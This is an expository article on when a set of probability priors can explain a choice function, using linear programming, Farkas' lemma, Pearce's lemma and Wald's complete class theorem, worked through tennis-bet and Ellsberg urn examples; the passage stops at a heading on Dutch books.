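# When a set of priors can explain a choice function: tests by linear programming and Farkas' lemma

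## What does it mean for a set of priors to explain a choice function?

A choice function takes each set of options an agent might face and returns the options the agent finds acceptable. It describes behaviour without assuming anything about the beliefs behind it. Expected-utility theory, by contrast, holds that a rational agent assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out, weights an option's value in each case by that probability, and takes an option with the highest total. One can therefore ask whether some probability distribution or, more liberally, some set of distributions would produce a given choice function. When there are finitely many possibilities and the values of the outcomes are known, the answer depends on whether systems of linear inequalities have a solution. Linear programming, the standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can determine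 this. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a system has no solution, there is a proof of this that anyone can check by arithmetic.

### States, options and menus

Suppose two tennis players are about to meet and somebody has to decide how to bet. Either player 1 wins (state 1) or player 2 wins (state 2). In general there are n states, the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out, and exactly one of them obtains. An option is a list of n numbers, the utilities the agent would receive in the various states. Three options will do for most purposes, and they come from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*:

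- f = (0, 1), a bet on player 2
- g = (1, 0), the mirror-image bet on player 1
- h = (0.4, 0.4), a sure payment for staying out of it

(The tennis example is added for illustration, but its numbers come from the source.) A menu is the finite set of options available in one decision, such as {f, h} or {f, g, h}. For each menu A, the choice function C returns a non-empty subset C(A) of options that the agent does not reject.

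A prior is a probability distribution over the states, p = (p₁, …, pₙ), with no negative entries and a sum of 1. The expected utility of an option a under p is

p·a = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ.

If the bettor gives player 2 a probability of 0.7, then f is worth 0.7, g is worth 0.3 and h is worth 0.4, so f is best. To compare two options, we need only their difference vector, which is one option's utilities minus the other's in each state. Option a does at least as well as b under p exactly when p·(a − b) ≥ 0. For f against h, the difference vector is (−0.4, 0.6), and the condition is p₂ ≥ 0.4.

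That inequality is linear in p because the utilities are fixed numbers. If the utilities were unknown too, every term would be a product of two unknowns, and the simple methods would no longer apply directly. Starting with known utilities also lets us study probability judgement by itself, which is why Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, takes them as precisely given.

The other restrictions mostly avoid technical problems. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, assume finitely many states to avoid disputes about how probability behaves over infinitely many events. Finite menus guarantee at least one best option. If a menu offered every amount from 0 up to, but not including, 1, each amount would be worse than a slightly larger one, so a utility maximiser would have nothing to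 accept.

### Acceptable without being equally good

C(A) often has several members. If the agent has a single prior, these options must be tied, because options that all maximise expected utility have equal expected utility. On another reading, given by De Bock (2020) in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, C(A) contains the options that remain after the agent rejects the others, and the available information may not let the agent choose among them. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, gives the example of a rule that removes every dish containing meat from a restaurant menu. The remaining dishes all lack meat, but they need not be equally good.

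Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish the two readings. Suppose the bettor accepts both f and g, and f is then increased by 0.05 in each state. If f and g were tied, the bettor should now accept only the improved f. A bettor who was unable to rank them may well still accept both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) applies the same test to a choice between the military and the priesthood. A slightly higher military salary need not settle the choice, which suggests that the two careers were not exactly equal to begin with.

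The distinction also matters for evidence. A pick is the single option that the agent actually takes. If the agent picks f from {f, g}, we learn that f was acceptable but not whether g was.

### Choosing with more than one prior

The idea that a rational agent might work with several priors owes much to the philosopher Isaac Levi and his *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's view that "it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement". A bettor who knows nothing about either player in a tennis match seems a fair example. Levi represents such a person by a credal set P, a non-empty set of priors, each of which the person may use to calculate expected utilities. Levi also required P to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, but Seidenfeld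 and his co-authors dropped that requirement.

Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, calls a prior permissible or impermissible, never true or false. He argues that the priors in P can't be rival hypotheses of which one is correct. Suppose someone is undecided between a probability of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 that player 1 will win. If these were hypotheses, the person could assign them probabilities x and 1 − x. The probability of a win would then be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), a single number (0.5 if x is one half), and the person would no longer be undecided between 0.9 and 0.1. If the person is also undecided about x, the same problem arises for the possible values of x. On Levi's view, options that come out best under some permissible prior "have not been prohibited from being chosen", as far as expected utility is concerned.

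This is the rule of E-admissibility. In symbols, an option a in the menu A is E-admissible when

(∃p ∈ P)(∀b ∈ A) p·a ≥ p·b.

In other words, at least one prior in the credal set makes a at least as good as everything else on the menu.

Seidenfeld and colleagues see a version of the rule in a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage drew the expected utilities of several options as straight lines over the probability of one of two events. He called one option "superfluous" because its line was not the highest at any probability, so no prior made it the best choice, even though no single rival beat it everywhere. Schervish and colleagues describe Savage's rule as a precursor, which he defended in connection with group decisions, whereas Levi's proposal lets one agent hold all the priors.

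A more permissive rule, maximality, has had the support of Amartya Sen and Peter Walley among others. It rejects an option only if one single rival has higher expected utility under every prior in the credal set. So a is maximal in A when

(∀b ∈ A)(∃p ∈ P) p·a ≥ p·b.

The two definitions differ only in the order of their quantifiers. E-admissibility requires a single prior under which a does at least as well in expectation as every rival, while maximality allows a different prior for each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but the converse is false, as the tennis bets will show.

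Gamma-maximin, a more cautious rule, scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the credal set P and accepts the options with the highest score. If P contains just one prior, all three rules amount to maximising expected utility.

### Three verdicts on one menu

Suppose the bettor's credal set contains every prior that gives player 2 a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the menu is {f, g, h}. Seidenfeld and colleagues use this case because each of the three rules gives a different answer.

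| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at p₂ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility at p₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility at p₂ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Lowest over the credal set | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| E-admissibility | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Maximality | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Gamma-maximin | rejects | rejects | accepts |

E-admissibility rejects h because one player or the other always has a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the two bets is always worth at least 0.5. This holds for every prior there is, inside the credal set or outside it. A coin toss between f and g makes the point without any prior at all. Such a lottery over options is a mixture, and its utility in each state is the weighted average of theirs: here 0.5 whoever wins, against 0.4 for h. (That comparison is the simplest case of the certificates that Farkas'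 lemma supplies.)

This argument doesn't work for maximality, because neither bet alone beats h under every prior in the credal set. The bet f does worse than h when p₂ is below 0.4, g does worse when p₂ is above 0.6, and the set contains priors of both kinds. If the coin toss is added to the menu, maximality rejects h as well. So whether maximality rejects h depends on whether the bettor can randomise. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available; Levi replies that menus containing all their mixtures are the exception.

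Levi also objects that maximality ignores relevant information about utilities. Suppose an agent regards every prior as permissible and can choose between two gambles, (55, −45) and (−45, 55), and doing nothing, (0, 0). Under every prior, at least one gamble has an expected value of at least 5, so E-admissibility rejects doing nothing. Subtracting 10 from every payoff of the gambles gives (45, −55) and (−55, 45). Doing nothing is then best whenever p₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and E-admissibility accepts all three options. Maximality accepts all three in both versions, because it compares options only in pairs and no option beats another under every prior in either version.

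Bradley nevertheless prefers maximality. Bradley discusses the condition that an option acceptable in each of two menus should stay acceptable when the menus merge. For example, a diner willing to have steak when the alternative is fish, and when the alternative is chicken, should still be willing to have steak when all three are on offer. E-admissibility violates this condition because it accepts h from {f, h} and from {g, h} but rejects it from {f, g, h}. Levi thinks one should expect this pattern from an agent whose options are not fully comparable. The pattern shows that choosing by a credal set can look quite different from choosing by a single prior.

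### Three questions about explanation

Seidenfeld and colleagues call a choice function coherent when there is a non-empty set of probability and utility pairs such that the accepted options are exactly those that maximise expected utility under some pair in the set. With utilities fixed, this is choice by E-admissibility with a set of priors. It is a demanding sense of "explain", and an observer who has seen only picks can't even apply it directly. Three questions need separating:

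1. **Does one prior explain all the picks?** There has to be a single p under which every pick is best in its own menu.
2. **Does some credal set permit all the picks?** Every pick has to be best under some prior in the set, but different picks may rely on different priors.
3. **Does some credal set reproduce the whole choice function?** In every menu, the E-admissible options have to be exactly the accepted ones, so the set must account for the rejections too.

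Suppose the bettor picks h from both {f, h} and {g, h}, but f from {f, g, h}. Picking h over f requires p₂ ≤ 0.4, and picking h over g requires p₂ ≥ 0.6, so no single prior explains the picks. The credal set running from 0.25 to 0.75 permits all of them. The bettor need not be confused, because Levi allows an agent to choose among E-admissible options by a secondary criterion, such as the highest minimum expected utility. By that criterion, the bettor picks h from each pair. In the full menu, h is no longer E-admissible, and f and g are tied.

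Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probability depends on the same contrast. An agent with imprecise probabilities is committed to one prior but can't say exactly what it is, so its choices across all menus must still fit a single prior. An agent with indeterminate probabilities has no such commitment. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, considers the distinction undervalued and points out that E-admissibility gives it a practical meaning. For example, the bettor's three picks are permissible for someone with indeterminate probabilities but not for someone with imprecise ones.

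Permitting picks is much easier than reproducing a choice function. Adding priors to a credal set can make more options E-admissible but never fewer, so if any credal set permits the picks, the set of all priors does. Rejections, however, restrict which priors the set can contain. If the bettor rejects h from {f, h}, every prior in the set must have p₂ above 0.4, and if the bettor also rejects h from {g, h}, every prior must have p₂ below 0.6. If the bettor then accepts both f and g from {f, g}, a set containing only p₂ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.55 would reproduce all these choices. The only single prior that would do so is p₂ = 0.5. If a bettor follows Gamma-maximin and takes only h from {f, g, h}, the answer to all three questions is no, because no prior makes h best.

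## When is an option best under at least one prior?

The simplest test concerns one option on one menu. Call the option u and its rivals b₁, …, bₘ. Each rival gives a difference vector dᵢ = u − bᵢ, and u is best under a prior p exactly when p·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i. So the test asks whether any numbers p₁, …, pₙ satisfy three conditions:

- pⱼ ≥ 0 for every state j
- p₁ + … + pₙ = 1
- p·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every rival i

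If no p satisfies these conditions, u is not E-admissible for any credal set. If some p does, u is E-admissible for any agent whose credal set contains that p. Whether this agent's set contains it has to be checked separately.

In the tennis example, suppose the sure payment is a variable amount c, so that h = (c, c), and the bets are still f = (0, 1) and g = (1, 0). Under a prior that gives player 2 probability p₂, f is worth p₂, g is worth 1 − p₂ and h is worth c. So h is best when p₂ ≤ c and p₂ ≥ 1 − c. Both can hold only if c is at least 0.5.

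| c | h − f | h − g | Half of each, added | Values of p₂ that make h best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (−0.1, −0.1) | none |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.5 only |
| 0.6 | (0.6, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 to 0.6 |

With two states, the prior has only one free number, p₂, and the answer is easy to see. We need a general method for larger problems, such as one with twenty states and a hundred rivals.

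### Linear programs

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear function, given linear equations and inequalities that its unknowns must satisfy. The test for u has the constraints but nothing to maximise. One can supply something by adding an unknown t:

maximise t, subject to p·dᵢ ≥ t for every rival i, pⱼ ≥ 0 for every state j, and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

For a given p, the largest permitted t is the expected utility of u minus that of its strongest rival. The program looks for a prior that maximizes this margin. Any prior satisfies the constraints if t is low enough, and t is bounded above because the utilities are fixed, so the program has a maximum, t*. If t* ≥ 0, the solver has found a prior under which u is best, and if t* < 0, no such prior exists. The lecture notes *A Theorem of the Alternative* also recommend using a linear program to determine whether a system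 of inequalities has a solution.

For h, the margins over f and g are c − p₂ and c − (1 − p₂). They add up to 2c − 1, so the smaller one is at most c − 0.5, and it equals c − 0.5 under the even prior. So t* is −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the three rows of the table. A negative t* also measures how far an option falls short of being best under some prior. Raising u by some amount in every state raises every margin by that amount, so at c = 0.4 the sure payment falls short by 0.1.

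The points that satisfy the constraints form a region with flat faces and corners, and if a linear function has a maximum on this region, it reaches that maximum at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. Because the region is convex, a corner that is at least as good as its neighbours is at least as good as every other point in the region. Interior-point methods move through the interior of the region, and the ellipsoid method encloses a solution in smaller and smaller ellipsoids. Nemirovski's (2011) course on linear optimisation covers all three approaches.

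If the answer is yes, the solver returns a prior, and we can confirm with a few multiplications that u is best under it. A "no" is harder to check, because we cannot try each of the infinitely many priors.

### Farkas' lemma

The Hungarian physicist Gyula Farkas found the remedy at the start of the twentieth century. According to Murty, in *Theorems of Alternatives for Systems of Linear Constraints*, Farkas was working on problems of mechanical equilibrium that Fourier had posed in 1798. Several related results now go by the name of Farkas' lemma. A standard version, which Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, states and proves, concerns a matrix A and a vector v. Exactly one of the following is true:

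1. There is a vector x with no negative entries such that Ax = v.
2. There is a vector y such that yA has no negative entries and y·v < 0.

The product Ax is a sum of the columns of A, weighted by the entries of x. If the weights are non-negative, the possible sums form a cone, a wedge that spreads out from the origin. Statement 1 means that v lies in this cone. Statement 2 means that v lies strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the whole cone lies on the other side or on the hyperplane itself. The vector y is perpendicular to this hyperplane.

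The two statements can't both be true. If Ax = v, then y·v = (yA)·x, which is a sum of products of non-negative numbers and so can't be negative. It is harder to show that one of them must be true. Suppose v is outside the cone. A cone with finitely many generating columns includes its boundary, so it contains a point z closest to v. Let y = z − v. Then y·z = 0, because otherwise scaling z slightly up or down would give a point of the cone closer to v. No point p of the cone has y·p < 0, because moving slightly from z towards p would then also give a closer point. Finally, y·v = y·z − y·y = −y·y, which is negative.

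To use the lemma on priors, turn the inequalities into equations. The condition p·dᵢ ≥ 0 is the same as p·dᵢ − sᵢ = 0 for some surplus sᵢ ≥ 0. The unknowns are now the probabilities and the surpluses, all non-negative. There is one equation for each rival, with 0 on the right, and one equation for the sum of the probabilities, with 1 on the right. If the system has no solution, the lemma supplies a number yᵢ for each rival's equation and a number y₀ for the last one, with these properties:

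- y₁d₁ⱼ + … + yₘdₘⱼ + y₀ ≥ 0 for every state j, where dᵢⱼ is the entry of dᵢ in state j (from the columns for the probabilities)
- −yᵢ ≥ 0 for every rival i (from the columns for the surpluses)
- y₀ < 0 (from the right-hand side)

Now let wᵢ = −yᵢ. These weights are non-negative, and the first property becomes

w₁d₁ⱼ + … + wₘdₘⱼ ≤ y₀ < 0 for every state j.

So either some prior makes u best, or some non-negative weights make the weighted sum of the difference vectors negative in every state. Border lists this version separately as Ville's alternative.

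The weights are a certificate that no prior makes h best, so there is no need to search through the priors. For c = 0.4, weighting h − f and h − g by one half each and adding them gives (−0.1, −0.1). If some prior made h best, h − f and h − g would both have non-negative expected values under it, and so would their weighted sum. But that sum is −0.1 whoever wins, so its expected value is −0.1 under any prior.

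The cone of difference vectors changes as the payment c rises. At c = 0.4, the vectors (0.4, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.4) span a cone that opens down and to the left, where both coordinates are negative. At c = 0.6, the cone opens up and to the right, and a separating line through the origin can take a range of tilts, each corresponding to a prior from 0.4 to 0.6. At c = 0.5, the vectors point in opposite directions, so the cone flattens into a line and only the even prior remains.

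*A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) gives a proof that needs no geometry. It uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time. Each inequality that involves a given unknown sets a lower or an upper limit on it. The method replaces these inequalities with new ones that require every lower limit to be no greater than every upper limit, and the unknown drops out. At c = 0.4 the lower limit on p₂ is 0.6 and the upper limit is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 ≤ 0.4. This false statement is the sum of the two original requirements, 0.4 − p₂ ≥ 0 and p₂ − 0.6 ≥ 0, so the certificate is a weight of 1 on each. In general, every new inequality is a non-negative combination of old ones, so a contradiction can be traced back to weights on the original inequalities. Ball notes that the number of inequalities grows as the method proceeds, so it is better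 for proofs than for large computations. The method also shows that when all the utilities are fractions, the prior or the certificate can consist of fractions too, so one can check either of them exactly.

### Pearce's lemma

The weights in a certificate can't all be zero, since their weighted sum is negative. Divide each of them by their total, so that they add up to 1. The weighted sum of the difference vectors is then

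w₁(u − b₁) + … + wₘ(u − bₘ) = u − (w₁b₁ + … + wₘbₘ).

The expression in the last brackets is the mixture that selects each rival bᵢ with probability wᵢ. The whole expression is negative in every state, so the mixture is better than u in every state. In other words, the mixture strictly dominates u. Conversely, if a mixture strictly dominates u, it has a higher expected utility than u under every prior. Its expected utility is an average of the rivals' expected utilities, so under each prior at least one rival must beat u. This gives the result known as Pearce's lemma:

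**An option is best under no prior exactly when some mixture of its rivals is better than it in every state.**

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information. A player doesn't know what the opponent will do, so the opponent's possible strategies are the states, and a belief about the opponent is a prior. A rational player won't use a strategy that is best under no belief, and we can use the lemma to identify these strategies from the payoffs alone.

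Another proof treats the choice as a game. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) imagine that nature picks a prior to minimize the agent's gain from abandoning u, while the agent picks a mixture to maximize it. If u is best under no prior, an agent who moves after nature can always secure a gain. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the agent can secure the same gain when moving first. So there is a single mixture that is better than u under every prior, including the priors that put probability 1 on a single state.

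The linear program solves the same game. Its optimal prior is nature's best move, and the weights the solver computes alongside it are the agent's. At c = 0.4, the even prior limits the agent's gain to 0.1, and the half-and-half mixture guarantees 0.1. The dominating mixture need not be unique. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that any lottery that selects f with a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, and g otherwise, beats h in both states. They also note that a dominating mixture can always be chosen so that it is itself best under some prior. The solver's mixture has this property because it gives positive weight only to rivals that are tied for best under the optimal prior. A solver that stops at a corner gives positive weight to at most n rivals, so with two states the certificate needs at most two, however long the menu.

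In the certificate, the mixture only averages the rivals' utilities, so u is best under no prior even if the agent cannot randomise. The dispute between Levi and Walley over whether mixtures are available therefore affects what the agent could have done instead, but not the lemma.

Private information cannot justify an option that fails the test either. Suppose the bettor has had a tip from one player's doctor. The tip changes the bettor's probabilities, but they still form a probability distribution over the states, and the test covers every such distribution. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that, in a single decision, an action is rational for someone with some prior and some private signal exactly when it is best under some prior without any signal.

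This changes when an agent makes several decisions in sequence and receives information between them. De Oliveira and Lamba describe a chief executive who can invest 1 in a project and then either pull back or invest a second 1. The completed project returns 4 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The net payoffs in the good and bad states are (0, 0) for staying out, (2, −2) for investing twice, and (−1, −1) for investing once and pulling back. An observer who treats these as three options on one menu will conclude that investing once and pulling back is irrational, since staying out is better by 1 in both states. But the executive may have had good news before the first payment and bad news before the second, and never faced a single choice between (−1, −1) and (0, 0). Before applying the test, one therefore has to be sure that the agent could choose among all the options on the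 menu at one time, with the same information.

### Why a single rival is not enough

If one rival is better than u in every state, then no prior makes u best. Looking for such a rival is a simpler test, but an option that fails often has none. The bet f beats h in state 1 only if c is below 0, and g beats h in state 2 only if c is below 0. So when the payment c is at least 0 and below 0.5, neither bet beats h in both states, even though h is best under no prior.

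In another example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a firm must adopt one of two technologies. The right one for the state pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, so the options are (5, 3) and (3, 5). The firm can also wait, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so it gets at most 5δ even if it learns the state in the meantime. Either technology on its own guarantees 3, which rules out waiting when δ is below 3/5. Choosing between the technologies by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected payoff of 4, which rules out waiting when δ is below 4/5. At 4/5 or above, waiting makes sense for a firm that starts with an even prior and expects to learn the state. An analyst who compared waiting only with each technology on its own would wrongly conclude that it could be rational for any δ from 3/5 to just under 4/5.

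This happens because different priors may favour different rivals over u, so the order of the quantifiers matters, as it did for E-admissibility and maximality. A mixture of these rivals combines their partial advantages into one that holds in every state. If the credal set contains every prior, maximality rejects an option exactly when one rival beats it in every state, while E-admissibility rejects it exactly when a mixture of rivals does.

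### Priors that give every state a positive probability

The test so far allows priors that assign zero to some states, which is sometimes too permissive. Suppose rain might stop the tennis match, which adds a third state, and both bets pay 1 in that case. The options are then f = (0, 1, 1), g = (1, 0, 1) and h = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The expected utilities of f and g add up to 1 + p₃, where p₃ is the probability of rain. Since the expected utility of h is always 0.5, h can match both only if p₃ is zero. Only the prior (0.5, 0.5, 0) makes h best, so a bettor who thinks rain even slightly possible can't justify h by expected utility.

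One can therefore also require the prior that makes u best to give every state a positive probability. Either such a prior exists, or there is a certificate that it does not, consisting of non-negative weights for which the weighted sum of the difference vectors is positive in no state and negative in at least one. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights give a mixture of the rivals that weakly dominates u, meaning that it is at least as good as u in every state and better in at least one. In the rain example, half of h − f plus half of h − g is (0, 0, −0.5), so a coin toss between the bets f and g equals h if the match is played and beats it if it rains.

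This version follows from Motzkin's transposition theorem, which Border presents. It is a relative of Farkas' lemma that allows some of the inequalities to be strict, here pⱼ > 0. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) states both results for games. A strategy is strictly dominated by a mixture exactly when it is best under no belief, and weakly dominated by a mixture exactly when it is best under no belief that gives every opposing strategy a positive probability. Ball explains that stricter requirements are easier to contradict, so a weaker kind of dominance is enough to refute them.

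An option that fails only the stricter test has a milder fault. In the rain example, a bettor who takes h does worse than the coin toss only if it rains, whereas a bettor who takes h = (0.4, 0.4) does worse by 0.1 whatever happens. Seidenfeld and colleagues connect this second kind of failure with the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti's standard of incoherence, which requires a shortfall of at least some fixed amount in every state. They emphasise that this is a more serious fault than being weakly dominated, the standard used in the statistical theorems that Abraham Wald began to prove in the 1940s.

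### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald wanted to know which statistical procedures are worth considering. A decision rule specifies what a statistician should do for each possible set of data. Its performance depends on an unknown parameter, such as the true effect of a drug, so one can list its expected loss for each parameter value. With finitely many values, this list has the same form as an option, with the parameter values as states, except that lower numbers are better. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule weakly dominates it, that is, does at least as well for every parameter value and better for at least one. A Bayes rule minimises expected loss under some prior.

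*Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) gives the complete class theorem for finite problems: a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every parameter value a positive probability. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it is better (*The main theorems of decision theory*). Even a statistician who rejects priors can therefore consider only Bayes rules without losing anything.

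The proof uses the separation argument again. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses, one for each parameter value. If the statistician can also pick a rule by lottery, the points fill out a solid shape with flat faces, called the risk set. Admissible rules lie on its lower boundary, where no loss can fall unless another rises. Any point on that boundary has a hyperplane through it with the whole risk set on one side. The hyperplane's coefficients, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior, and the rule at that point minimises expected loss under it.

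A boundary point can have several supporting hyperplanes, some with a coefficient of zero, so Rougier's inference that the coefficients must all be positive does not hold. For example, if two rules have losses (0, 1) and (1, 0), the coefficients (1, 0) and (2, 1) both work at (0, 1). Motzkin's theorem fills this gap when there are finitely many rules, because it guarantees that an admissible point has at least one supporting hyperplane with only positive coefficients. The result would fail if the risk set were a disc. The disc's leftmost point is admissible, but the only line that touches the disc there is vertical, and it corresponds to a prior that gives the second parameter value zero probability.

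Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, first proves several theorems about two-player zero-sum games and then applies them to statistical decisions. Like Pearce's lemma, Wald's theorem depends on lotteries. Without them, h = (0.4, 0.4) would count as admissible against f and g, but no prior would make it best.

Rougier observes that a statistician may know that a rule is inadmissible without knowing which rule dominates it, and may reasonably keep using it in the meantime. This argument for keeping the rule is weak when the menu is finite and the utilities are known, because the computation that shows an option isn't best under any prior also produces a mixture that beats it.

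Lotteries also bring more cautious rules closer to expected utility. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) argues that a person who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as if maximising it. This holds even for Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the worst expected loss. For example, the bettor who follows Gamma-maximin takes h from {f, g, h}, although h is not best under any prior. If the menu also includes every mixture of the three, the bettor takes the fair coin toss between f and g, which guarantees 0.5 and is best under the even prior.

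## When can one prior explain choices from several menus?

An agent who has one prior has to use it for every decision. To find out whether one prior explains picks from several menus, we can therefore write down the inequalities for each pick and ask whether a single p satisfies them all. If the agent picks u from a menu that also contains b, the difference vector u − b represents an exchange that the agent has accepted: the agent could have had b and took u instead. Collect these vectors from all the menus in one list, d₁, …, d_N. Once they are in the list, it makes no difference which menu each one came from. The question is whether some prior satisfies p·dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, which is the system that tested a single option, with more rows. Farkas' lemma applies to it unchanged and gives the pooled theorem:

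**One prior explains all the picks exactly when no non-negative combination of the accepted exchanges is negative in every state.**

A combination that is negative in every state is a sure loss. For example, suppose an agent picks (1, −2) over (0, 0). The expected utility of (1, −2) is p₁ − 2(1 − p₁) = 3p₁ − 2, so this pick requires p₁ ≥ 2/3. From another menu, the agent picks (−2, 1) over (0, 0), which requires p₂ ≥ 2/3. A prior can explain either pick alone, but not both, because p₁ + p₂ = 1. The certificate gives each exchange a weight of 1, and the sum is (−1, −1).

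*Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) states the theorem for gambles that a person is willing to accept, and gives two linear programs for it. One looks for a probability distribution under which every gamble has a non-negative expected value. The other looks for non-negative stakes on the gambles that minimize the total payoff in the best state. The minimum is zero unless some choice of stakes loses in every state (a sure loss), in which case there is no minimum because doubling the stakes doubles the loss.

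The bettor who chose h = (0.4, 0.4) over f on one occasion and over g on another also fails this test, by the same certificate that ruled out h when all three options were on one menu. The conclusion is weaker with two menus, because each pick is best in its own menu under some priors, but no single prior makes both picks best.

Suppose a random device chooses the agent's menu independently of the state, giving each menu positive probability. A plan names one option from each menu. The agent's picks form a best plan under a prior p exactly when each pick is best in its own menu under p, so Pearce's lemma applies to plans. One prior therefore explains all the picks exactly when no mixture of plans has a higher expected payoff than the agent's plan in every state. If such a mixture exists, a certificate describes it, just as a certificate for one menu describes a mixture of options that beats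 the pick. For example, suppose a fair coin decides between the menus with (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Taking whichever gamble comes up has an expected payoff of −0.5 in both states, and always declining gives 0, so no single prior explains taking both gambles.

### Rejections and ties

A pick gives us only weak inequalities, since the other options may have been just as good. If we also know that the agent rejected b while accepting u, a single prior must satisfy p·(u − b) > 0. If the agent accepted both, the prior must satisfy p·(u − b) = 0, which is equivalent to the two weak inequalities p·(u − b) ≥ 0 and p·(b − u) ≥ 0.

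A single prior can't explain a tie between two bets that persists after one of them improves in every state, however slightly. Suppose a bettor accepts both f and g, and still accepts both after f improves by 0.05 in each state to become f⁺. This bettor has accepted f over g from the first menu and g over f⁺ from the second, so the exchanges are f − g and g − f⁺. They add up to f − f⁺ = (−0.05, −0.05), which is negative in both states.

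For strict inequalities we need Motzkin's theorem. Suppose the list contains weak comparisons w₁, …, w_r and at least one strict comparison s₁, …, s_q. Exactly one of the following is true:

1. Some prior p satisfies p·wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and p·sⱼ > 0 for every j.
2. Some non-negative weights, with a positive weight on at least one strict comparison, give a weighted sum that is positive in no state.

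Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true. Under the prior in statement 1, the weighted sum in statement 2 would have a positive expected value, which is impossible because that sum isn't positive in any state.

To see that one of them must be true, we first drop the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 and look for any vector x with no negative entries. If x·sⱼ > 0 for each of finitely many strict comparisons, we can multiply x by a large enough number to make every product at least 1, so we can replace the strict inequalities with x·sⱼ ≥ 1. If the new system has a solution x, it can't be zero, so dividing it by the sum of its entries gives a prior. If there is no solution, Farkas' lemma gives non-negative weights for which the weighted sum of the vectors is not positive in any state, while the weighted sum of the right-hand sides (0 for weak comparisons, 1 for strict ones) is positive.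 Some strict comparison must therefore have a positive weight.

Border (1984), in *Aspects of normative decision theory*, describes choices to which this applies. Daniel Ellsberg asked people to choose between two urns. Urn A holds 30 red, 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and urn B holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In one bet a person wins $100 if the ball drawn is red or black, and in another if it is red or yellow. The person chooses which urn to draw from for each bet. Many people preferred urn A both times.

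Winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has a utility of 0, and the state is the colour of the ball that urn B would yield. Drawing from urn A is then worth 2/3 in every state. We also know that a third of the balls in urn B are red, so a bet on red from urn B should be worth the same as a sure utility of 1/3.

| Comparison | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A over urn B when red or black wins (strict) | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
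| Urn A over urn B when red or yellow wins (strict) | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Bet on red from urn B against 1/3 for sure (tie) | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is never positive and two comparisons are strict, so no prior fits. Either preference alone would make sense for someone who suspects that urn B has few black balls, or few yellow ones. Without the tie, the prior (0, 1/2, 1/2) would fit both preferences, but a person who knows what is in the urn has no reason to give red a probability of 0.

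### Adding the constant 1

The theorem for picks requires a sum that is negative everywhere, while Motzkin's theorem requires only a sum that is nowhere positive. We can reconcile them by adding the vector (1, …, 1) to the list as a strict comparison, which represents taking 1 for certain instead of nothing. Its expected value is 1 under every prior, so adding it excludes no priors.

Suppose no other comparison is strict. The certificate must then give the constant some positive weight ε. Since the total is not positive in any state, the accepted exchanges alone add up to −ε or less in every state, which is a sure loss. Conversely, if the exchanges add up to a sure loss, we can add a small enough multiple of the constant without making the total positive in any state.

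In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Mierzewski (2025) takes the same step for events, where the constant 1 represents the comparison of the certain event with the impossible one. Other strict comparisons give other versions of the test.

| Strict comparisons in the list | What they require of the prior | What the certificate looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 1 only | Nothing further | Accepted exchanges add up to a negative amount in every state |
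| For each state, 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere | Every state has a positive probability | Accepted exchanges add up to a positive amount in no state and a negative one in at least one |
| The agent's rejections | Each rejected option is strictly worse than the accepted ones | The sum is positive in no state, with some weight on a rejection |

### Betting prices and Dutch books

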